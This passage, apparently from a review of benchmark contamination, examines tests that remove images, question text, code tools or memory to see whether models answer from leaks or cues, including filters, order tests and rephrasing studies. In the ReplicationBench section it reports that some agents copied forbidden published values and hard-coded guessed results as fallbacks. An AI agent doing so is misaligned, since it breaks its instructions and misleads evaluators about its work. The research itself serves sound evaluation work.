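Beating the other models and the radiologists is less impressive than it sounds. Asadi and colleagues mention no similar training for the leading models, and they did not train a model on the same 100,000 questions with the images included, which would show how much the X-rays add. The radiologists were three residents, doctors still in training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.3%.

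Models also did fairly well on ReXVQA without special training. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five general models 500 of its questions without the images. The models averaged 61%, compared with 25% for random guessing. General knowledge and cues in the wording evidently help even before a model has learned the dataset's patterns.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, developed a way to separate what a model already knows from what it can learn from a dataset. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested every part. They then compare the result with the same model's score before training.

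On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%, partly because "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro was derived, training made almost no difference (34.2% before and 33.6% after). Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. It probably relied on general knowledge or memorised answers, because the benchmark has few patterns for a model to learn.

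### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also compared removing the images without telling the model to removing them and saying so. In the second case, they gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, but told it that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, scores were higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, higher with announced removal in five, and tied in two. If neither kind of removal had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

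The researchers suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. That is possible, but the two prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that announced the missing image also asked for a written reason, and the announcement contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. The comparison also covered only GPT-5.1, and the researchers did not examine its internal workings.

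Telling a model that the image is missing can hide flawed questions. Benchmark developers often ask models to guess without the image, then remove the questions the models get right. If models guess worse when they know the image is missing, this check will miss some questions that they could answer in an ordinary test without using the image.

To find such questions, a tester should therefore remove the image without announcing it and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. A second run that announces the removal is also useful, since some models may refuse to answer unless told to guess. Testing whether a model detects the missing image requires a separate prompt that allows it to decline.

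With the images removed, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset. The name contains almost no information about any particular question, so the model had probably learned something about these datasets in training.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer. Each candidate model first answers every question without the images. The filter then removes every question that any model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

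Filtering with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (23%), 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 (26%) and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 (25%).

The main problem is that the filter treats a single lucky guess as proof that a question is flawed. Suppose a question has five options and nobody can answer it without the image. Each model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, so the chance that at least one of three independent guessers gets it right is:

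1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The filter would therefore remove almost half of a sound benchmark, or 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if the questions were yes/no. Adding more models would increase the share removed.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the same rule with five models. It flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% it would have flagged with five independent guessers. The rate was lower with the models because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions. Blind guesses rarely succeed on these, so this result is better evidence that models can answer some questions without the image.

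All three models did better than chance on MicroVQA, so luck alone doesn't explain how many questions the filter removed. But their correct answers overlapped little. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', about 219 questions would have survived, close to the actual 240. If most of the correct answers had come from a fixed set of leaked or obvious questions, the models would have got the same ones right and many more would have survived. It seems more likely that cues helped the models narrow down the options on many questions, and that they then guessed among those left.

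The filter also discards a lot of expert work. According to *MicroVQA* (2025), experts took 30–40 minutes to write each question, so the 802 discarded questions took at least 400 hours to write.

The scores on the remaining MicroVQA questions suggest a second problem. With the images restored, Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and GPT-5.1 15.4%, compared with 61.5–68.8% on the full benchmark. GPT-5.1 answered about 37 of the 240 questions correctly, fewer than the 48 (20%) expected from random guessing, which is odd for a model given the images. Random guessing would do this badly only about 4% of the time, but with three models to compare, one such result could still be chance.

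The likely cause is a selection effect, because the filter doesn't remove sound questions at random. Random removal would not change a model's accuracy with images. Suppose GPT-5.1 is unsure between two cell types and leans towards the same one with or without the image. If that answer is right, the filter removes the question. If it is wrong, the question can survive, and GPT-5.1 will probably get it wrong again when it sees the image. The filtered set therefore contains too many questions on which the model's first guess is wrong. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on this set.

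Questions with a wrong stored answer are also more likely to survive filtering, because good models' answers tend to be marked wrong both with and without the image. Models can also score below chance for other reasons. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that two small models scored 21.9% on four-option questions without images, and attributes this to a habit of choosing one answer position. This explanation seems less likely for a model that had the images and scored 61.5% on the full benchmark.

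Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean supports only relative comparisons between the models used to build it. Even those comparisons are uncertain. Filtering changed the ranking on two benchmarks, but in both cases the two models that swapped places scored so closely afterward that chance could explain their order. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had already found that filtering with one model can make a test unfairly hard for related models.

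A better filter could have each model answer every question four times, with the options in a new order each time, and remove only the questions that a model got right all four times. If three models guessed independently at random, this filter would remove about 0.5% of the questions in a sound five-option benchmark. The true loss would be higher, because a model that happens to prefer the right option will keep choosing it.

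Any filter also needs a comparison with random removal. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, targeting those with predictable answers. For one trained model, the gap between its scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. Asadi and colleagues report no such comparison for B-Clean.

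### What the image adds, and teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that models answer without images because ordinary training gives them little reason not to. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer, A, from a question, Q, and an image, V. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image is the information that the image adds to the question:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

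Here H measures uncertainty about the answer. If the answer to a question is "yes" for half the images, and the image always settles it, the image adds one bit of information. If the answer is "yes" for 90% of the images, the image adds only 0.47 bits, and a model that always answers "yes" is close to the best possible result. Training data also rarely contain a missing or wrong image, so the model has little chance to learn how to respond to one.

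Instead of measuring this quantity directly, the researchers measured how much the image improved the accuracy of five models on questions from ten datasets. The table gives averages over the five models, excluding empty replies.

| Dataset | Without image (%) | With image (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12 | 89 | 77 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9 | 84 | 75 |
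| InfographicVQA | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| ReXVQA | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Video-MMMU | 39 | 49 | 11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| MicroVQA | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41 | 43 | 1 |

The large gains on documents make sense, because a model can rarely guess the total on an invoice it hasn't seen. The small gains are less reliable because most of the models were limited to 128 output tokens. This limit cut off longer answers and probably explains why they scored only 10% on MMMU-Pro with the images. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, models with room to reason gained 17–40 points from the images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

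An average gain can also hide questions that a model gets right only without the correct image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore separately counts the questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained without images scored 56% on PathVQA with the correct images and 65% with shuffled ones. The test had only 100 questions, so the difference could be chance, but the correct images weren't helping much.

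To teach models to decline questions, Ahmed and colleagues first trained them to match each question with its image. The researchers then showed the models each training question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The models had to answer when the image was correct and decline otherwise.

The experiment covered ten models, some trained more than once, for 15 training runs in all. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45–88% of the cases where it was blank or wrong, compared with 3–18% after training. These figures come from an automatic judge that was stricter than human reviewers, so the true rates are probably lower. Examples of refusing unanswerable questions about valid images did not have this effect, so the training had to include blank and wrong images.

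The remaining failures were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure rate fell from 74% to under 1% on blank images but only from 38% to 24% on similar wrong ones. The model also declined more valid questions, 15% on average, up from 3%. In one run, InternVL3-8B declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%.

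Training a model to decline makes it safer when an image fails to load, but it also makes the removal test less informative. The model will score close to zero without the image even on questions it could answer from the text, and B-Clean would then keep those questions. The model may still rely on the text when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that this reliance isn't directly visible in a model's answer, and infers it by comparing answers with and without the image. That comparison doesn't work if the model declines whenever the image is missing. A tester would need to use a text-only model instead, or swap the image for one that changes the correct answer, as Gu and colleagues did.

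## Mathematics problems with part of the question removed

Many mathematics benchmarks require only the text of the question, so there is no tool or image to take away. A tester can instead remove necessary information by cutting the question short. Nobody can work out the answer to a question that stops after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", so a model that gives the right answer anyway was probably trained on the problem.

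Questions with part of the text removed provide some of the clearest evidence that models memorise benchmark items. They are less useful for measuring how much memorisation raises a score, since a model may remember a problem that it could also solve. To measure that, researchers write new problems or change the old ones. In 2024, scores on these tests fell by several points for many smaller models and by little or nothing for most of the strongest ones.

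### Completing the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem and let them continue the text. They recorded how often a model reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer. They mainly tested Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, with Llama 3.1 for comparison.

The question about positive integers comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. From those opening words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that the rest of the question asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. It then answered 7, which is right because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question and answered that.

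The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. AMC and AIME are American school competitions. AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench came out after the model.

| Benchmark | Problems | Missing text reproduced from first 60% (%) | Correct with full question (%) | Correct with first 60% (%) | Correct with first 40% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
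| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The exact completions are the strongest evidence of contamination. A model can sometimes predict how a question ends without having seen it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five problems from each of the two new sets when given 80% of the text. When given 60%, it completed none of them but still completed more than half of MATH-500, which is very hard to explain without contamination. Not every old benchmark is affected, though, since the model could complete almost nothing from MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

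The fall in answer rate from 53.6% on MATH-500 to 2% on LiveMathBench is hard to interpret because the model solved only 7% of LiveMathBench with the full questions. Llama 3.1 8B is a poor comparison for the same reason. It answered only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the whole question and 2.4% from the first 60%. The chat version of Llama is a better comparison. It scored 43.6% with full questions and 15.0% with the first 60%, so it retained 34% of its score, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

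The two AIME exams are a fairer comparison because they come from the same competition in consecutive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 2024 problems whether it saw the whole question or only 40% of it. It solved five of the 2025 problems with the full text and none with 60% of it. Each exam has only 30 problems, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. A model that could answer 5% of these truncated questions would still score zero on 30 of them about a fifth of the time. But the pattern held when Wu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem. With 40% of the text, accuracy was 14.2% on the 2024 exam and zero on the 2025 one.

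A model that answers a truncated question correctly may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, rather than memorised the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. If it had solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would have got about 39% of the benchmark right, but it got 53.6%. It may also have recalled some answers, or the problems it remembered may be easier than average. Some continuations also reach the right answer without matching the missing text exactly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included worked solutions, because the continuations contained orderly reasoning and unexecuted Python code.

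The test works best on base models, which have only learned to continue text. The 14-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3, the next generation (2025), reproduced the missing text of 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. The chat version, which had further training, reproduced only 7.4%. That training probably hides most of the memorized text rather than erasing it, because a chat model tends to respond to a message instead of continuing it. A low completion rate in a chat model is therefore weak evidence that it was not trained on the benchmark.

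### Rewards given at random

The Qwen results also cast doubt on the idea that a model can learn to reason better from random rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program rewards each correct final answer, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, which seemed to support the idea.

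Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewarding each attempt with 50% probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose noticeably. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse, and the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained very little.

Much of the improvement came from the model learning to handle the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the reply, rather than from getting better at mathematics. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on plain questions but only 50.6% on questions in the template. Training brought the second score back towards the first.

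To test whether memory explained the rest, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each problem combines random numbers in up to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained the model on problems with five and ten steps. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards but not reliably with random ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

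They also propose a mechanism by which random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already confident about. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to 20% above or below its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and random pushes up and down leave a net increase. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both can take effect, so the pushes roughly cancel out.

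However, a model can be confident because it remembers an answer or because it is good at that kind of problem, and this mechanism would work in both cases. The arithmetic problems can't distinguish between these explanations, because they differ from MATH-500 in much more than novelty. For example, one of the answers is 8586.00036544592, and the program gave partial credit for close answers. A better test would use new competition problems of about the same difficulty as MATH-500.

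Whatever the mechanism, a higher score on MATH-500 is poor evidence of better reasoning in a model that can write out half of the problems from memory.

### New problems in the same style

A model that remembers a benchmark may still be good at mathematics. Researchers can test this by writing new problems as similar as possible to the old ones and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new test set modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, working from three GSM8K examples and a target number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed.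 They then selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, compared with 1,319 in GSM8K's test set.

Models could score lower on GSM1k simply because its problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared its difficulty with GSM8K's in several ways. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore seems to be about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

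The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores around 85%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 3 points between sets of this size. The largest drops are therefore real, but a small drop in a single model is weak evidence of overfitting.

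Even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Its developer is unlikely to have removed the benchmark from the training data of just one model, so Zhang and colleagues think Mistral Large had probably seen GSM8K too but was good enough to solve new problems about as well. This is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data.

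Contamination also doesn't fully explain which models overfit. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a possible sign of having trained on it, tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models assigned the text relatively low probability. The Llemma models hardly overfit, although they assigned it very high probability and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without leaking it, for example by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

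### The same problem with new numbers

Turning old problems into templates and changing the details takes less work than writing a thousand new problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 GSM8K problems, marked the names and numbers that could vary, and generated 50 versions of each.

In one problem, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question asks for the price of a 60-minute call. The first 10 minutes cost $6 and the other 50 cost $25, so the answer is $31. If p is the first price, q the second, a the minute at which the price changes and t the length of the call, the template for the answer is:

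cost = a × p + (t − a) × q

An altered version might price a 50-minute call at $0.70 a minute for the first 20 minutes and $0.40 a minute after that. The correct answer is now 20 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.40 = $26. A model that applies the rule will give $26, while one that recites the old answer will give $31. Any other wrong answer probably means that the model miscalculated or misread the question. Counting how often models gave the old answer would therefore test for memorisation more directly, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report only accuracy.

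The table compares each model's score on the 100 original problems with its average score over the 50 altered sets. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's scores across those sets. The last column shows the drop from the original score to the average, divided by the spread.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Spread (points) | Drop (points) | Drop ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
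| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

If the original problems were another set from the same templates, a model's score on them would usually fall within two standard deviations of its average. Most of the drops in the table are within that range, but those of Phi-2 and Gemma2-9B are harder to explain by chance.

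Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models, using a statistical test that treats the score on the original 100 problems as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova and colleagues argued that the original score is also uncertain, and that the drops are not significant once the test allows for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that result under those assumptions but reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so any variation between versions is a sign of fragile reasoning. That is a reasonable argument about reasoning, but variation between versions doesn't show that a model had seen the original.

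Twenty-one of the 25 models also scored higher on the original problems than on the typical altered set. This is weaker evidence than it seems because every model took the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, most models would score lower on the altered ones. Five pairs of base and chat models also have identical published scores on the altered problems, so there may be fewer than 25 separate results.

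The altered problems are probably a little harder. They have more three-digit answers, and Gemma2-9B got 98.3% of its individual calculations right on them, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. Over four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic could therefore account for around 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. This fits both explanations, because a name change leaves a memorised answer correct and makes the arithmetic no harder.

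Mirzadeh and colleagues also deliberately made problems harder. If the phone call's price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the original 60-minute call costs $24. If a 25% discount then applies to bills over $10, it costs $18. With both additions, Gemma2-9B's average accuracy fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. Such drops show how well a model handles longer problems, but they are not evidence of memorisation, because the task is harder.

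The same applies to their best-known test, which adds an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On these problems, o1-preview answered 77.4% correctly, GPT-4o 63.1% and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Being misled by irrelevant details is a real weakness, but a memorised answer can't explain it.

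All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The closest comparison for newer models is the test with altered SWE-bench repositories, in which agents kept most of their scores.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Another test checks whether a model has memorized a whole benchmark file, without asking it any of the questions. The order of the problems in most benchmarks is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor the published order than any other, but one trained on it may have learned which problem follows which.

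Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester joins all the problems into one long text in their published order and calculates how probable the model finds it. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every next token. The tester then shuffles the problems many times and repeats the calculation for each new order. If m is the number of shuffled orders and k is the number that the model finds more probable than the published one, the chance of a result at least this extreme without contamination is:

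p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order has a higher log probability than all 99 shuffled orders, p is 1/100, or 1%. Reaching much smaller values this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It splits the file into sections and, in each one, compares the published order's log probability with the average over shuffled orders. It then tests whether the published order scores higher across the sections.

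They checked the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets. The method easily detected every set that appeared ten or more times. It became reliable at about four copies and missed all three sets that appeared only once.

The tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a text they choose, but not the training data or the model's parameters. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open model. A company that provides only written replies would have to run the test itself or give outsiders more access.

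A positive result shows the model has probably seen the file. It doesn't show which answers the model remembers or whether remembering them raised its score. A file without answers could produce the same result.

A negative result is also limited, because the test can miss a file that appeared only once, or in a different order or wording. For example, the order test showed no sign of GSM8K in Mistral 7B (p = 0.51), although Zhang and colleagues found that the Mistral family systematically did better on GSM8K than on new problems. Mistral 7B may have been trained on the problems in another form, or the family may have overfitted without a leak.

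The test can also give false positives if the published order isn't arbitrary. For example, if a file groups questions about the same passage, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by running the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, so the benchmarks could not have been in its training data. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged all but one as contaminated on multilingual benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage, so a higher probability for its published order is not strong evidence of contamination.

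### Leaks in different words

Developers often try to prevent contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words or characters that match a benchmark. This misses reworded problems. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three. The problem and answer are the same, but a search for ten matching words in a row finds nothing.

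To measure how much such copies could matter, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of the GSM8K test problems. Its score on the original problems rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. An accidental leak would probably have a much smaller effect than this deliberate training, but reworded copies do occur in real training data. For each problem in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, they retrieved the most similar examples from a public training set of programming exercises written by a language model, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a reworded copy. They found copies of 12.8% of the problems.

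Tests for exact memorisation can also miss a leaked question that has been reworded. A model that has seen only the new wording may be unable to complete the original question, and it will not have seen the questions in their published order. Changing the numbers is more likely to reveal the leak. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, she earns $26, but a model that has memorised only the answer will still say $18.

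## Research tasks with code execution removed, where little success remains

Models are much less likely to answer correctly without the tool when the answer is a number that takes substantial computation to find. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of published astrophysics papers. When the agents couldn't run code, no model got more than 8.3% of the answers right. But the agents also did badly with code, so for some models accuracy fell less than that figure suggests.

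### Reproducing a paper's numbers

ReplicationBench has 111 tasks based on 20 peer-reviewed papers, whose authors helped write the tasks. The agent receives a paper's text and data, and has up to six hours to write and run programs. The tasks would take an expert anywhere from a few minutes to several weeks.

In one of the easiest tasks, the agent must count the stars in a table from the Gaia space telescope that lie within 250 parsecs of the Sun and have good enough measurements. The answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent must build a program that calculates gravitational forces between particles, then report the program's typical error, which is 0.000011.

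The papers contain many of these answers, so Ye and colleagues had a language model copy out each paper with the relevant values masked. They then had a model search the masked text for any values that remained. They also removed the figures.

The grader accepts a number within the paper's tolerance, which allows for small differences between equally correct methods. If a task asks for several numbers, all of them must be right.

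### Guessing without running code

Masking can't remove results that a model learned in training. To estimate how often models can answer from memory, Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and required the models to submit a best guess for every task. They took ten samples per paper, with and without extended reasoning.

The table compares these results with the scores of agents that could run code. The retained share is based on the guesses made with extended reasoning. The last column comes from a separate experiment that left the papers' values unmasked.

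| Model | No code (%) | No code, extended reasoning (%) | With code (%) | Retained share (%) | With code, values unmasked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.1 | 5.0 | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1 | 5.4 | 19 | 28 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9 | 6.0 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | 8.1 | 19 | 43 | 46 |
| o3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 16 | 52 | 24 |
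| o4-mini | 7.1 | 8.0 | 14 | 57 | 23 |

With extended reasoning, the average success rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.1%, and no model's rate changed by more than 1.3 points. If the models had been estimating answers from physical principles, more reasoning would probably have helped more.

Ye and colleagues call these figures memorisation rates, but a correct guess can also come from luck or general knowledge of astrophysics. The averages don't show whether a model answers the same few tasks correctly every time or many different tasks correctly once in a while. The benchmark's main score gives every paper equal weight, and two of the papers have only two tasks each. If the guesses were averaged in the same way, a model that always answered one of those four tasks correctly would score 2.5% from that task alone.

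The shares of their scores that models kept without code look worse than the raw success rates. o3 and o4-mini kept more than half, mainly because they did so little with the tools when they had them. Half of o4-mini's runs with code ended within about two minutes, and it completed only 61% of the tasks. Without code, it had to guess on every task, so some of its correct guesses may have been on tasks it would otherwise have skipped. Claude 4.5 Sonnet typically worked for 40 minutes and kept less than a quarter of its score.

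Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern, but warn that the measured rate is not a strict upper bound on contamination. They don't elaborate, though the test could miss contamination in at least two ways. First, a model may be unable to state a published result from memory but recognise it when a program prints it. An agent whose code produces two plausible values could then pick the published one. Second, a model may remember a paper's method or code, which is useful only if it can run programs. This is a real possibility because Ye and colleagues chose papers that are easy to reproduce, and astrophysicists often publish their code.

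### Why the answers are hard to guess

A model has no list of options to choose from, and many answers have several digits. Suppose the grader accepted any star count within 1% of 864,268, a range about 17,000 wide. A model that knew only that the count was between 100,000 and 1 million, and guessed at random within those limits, would be right about 2% of the time.

Requiring several numbers makes guessing harder still. In one task from an extension of the benchmark, the model must give three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, each with a median and the two ends of its uncertainty range. A model familiar with the field may be able to estimate where the peaks are. But if it had a 50% chance of getting each of the nine numbers within tolerance, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only 0.2% of the time (0.5⁹). Its errors would probably be related, which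 would make success somewhat more likely.

Short answers offer less protection against guessing. An expert who guessed that the gravity program's typical error was about 0.00001 would be only 9% off, so whether the guess passed would depend on the tolerance.

### Leaving the published values in the text

Masking matters because some agents copy an answer if they can see it. Ye and colleagues gave agents the unmasked papers along with the usual tools. They report that some agents raised their scores by 15 to 20 points or more by copying values, often after several failed attempts at the calculation, although the prompt forbade copying.

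In the published scores, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much, rising from 19% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained 7 to 9 points. The other three models scored 2 to 3 points lower, probably by chance, since each unmasked score comes from a single run. These three had access to many of the answers but apparently made little use of them.

Agents can also invent results when a calculation fails. Human experts found some early runs in which agents had written a best guess into their programs as a fallback. Ye and colleagues say that language models can catch most such cases by reading the transcripts. They also report that they saw no guessing or cheating in the final runs, after they improved the prompts and masking.

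### Questions about private or recent data

Another approach is to choose questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have seen in training. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt, with 1,530 questions that an agent answers by using tools such as a database filter, a text search and a calculator. Some of the data were very recent at the time, such as flight records from 2022. Other data, such as daily coffee prices, were so detailed that a model was unlikely to remember them.

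The researchers also invented a set of personal diaries. They had ChatGPT make up names and events, then combined these at random with dates to produce about 9,500 entries. A question might ask what a certain person did between two times on a certain day.

Without tools, ChatGPT answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones. The same underlying model scored 36.8% and 8.2% with ReAct, a method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. An older model using ReAct achieved the best result on the easy questions, 43.1%.

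Nearly all the easy questions ChatGPT answered correctly without tools came from two of the eight data sources. It scored 26% on school mathematics problems and 15% on questions about businesses listed on Yelp, but averaged under 1% on the other six sources, including 0% on the diary questions.

Zhuang and colleagues took the mathematics problems from GSM8K, choosing ones that ChatGPT got wrong. But a model's answers vary between attempts, so one failure doesn't prove that it can't solve a problem. On these problems, the ReAct version of the same model scored 23%, slightly less than ChatGPT scored without tools.

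Some Yelp questions were easy for a different reason. In one of the 11 question templates, the question about a business's postal code includes that code. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a business is still open.

Recent data also become less effective as a safeguard over time. Flight records from 2022 were too new to be in the training data of 2023 models, but later models may have trained on them. The invented diaries are safer, but only until a model trains on the published copy.

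### Random strings as answers

A random string is much harder to guess than a fact about the world. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses such strings to test whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions on the same software project. Each of the 60 tasks has three sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer says early on that a module's exports must contain a particular private marker. In the last session, the agent must write the export code without being told the marker again, and hidden tests check that the code reproduces it exactly.

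Here the critical tool is the agent's memory of earlier sessions, which the tester can remove while leaving its other tools. For the new tasks, a language model wrote the text with placeholders, and software filled them with strings from a cryptographic random number generator. This prevents the language model from choosing a string that looks random but that another model might also generate.

If each string has L characters, chosen independently from an alphabet of A characters, the chance of guessing it in one attempt is:

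p = 1 / Aᴸ

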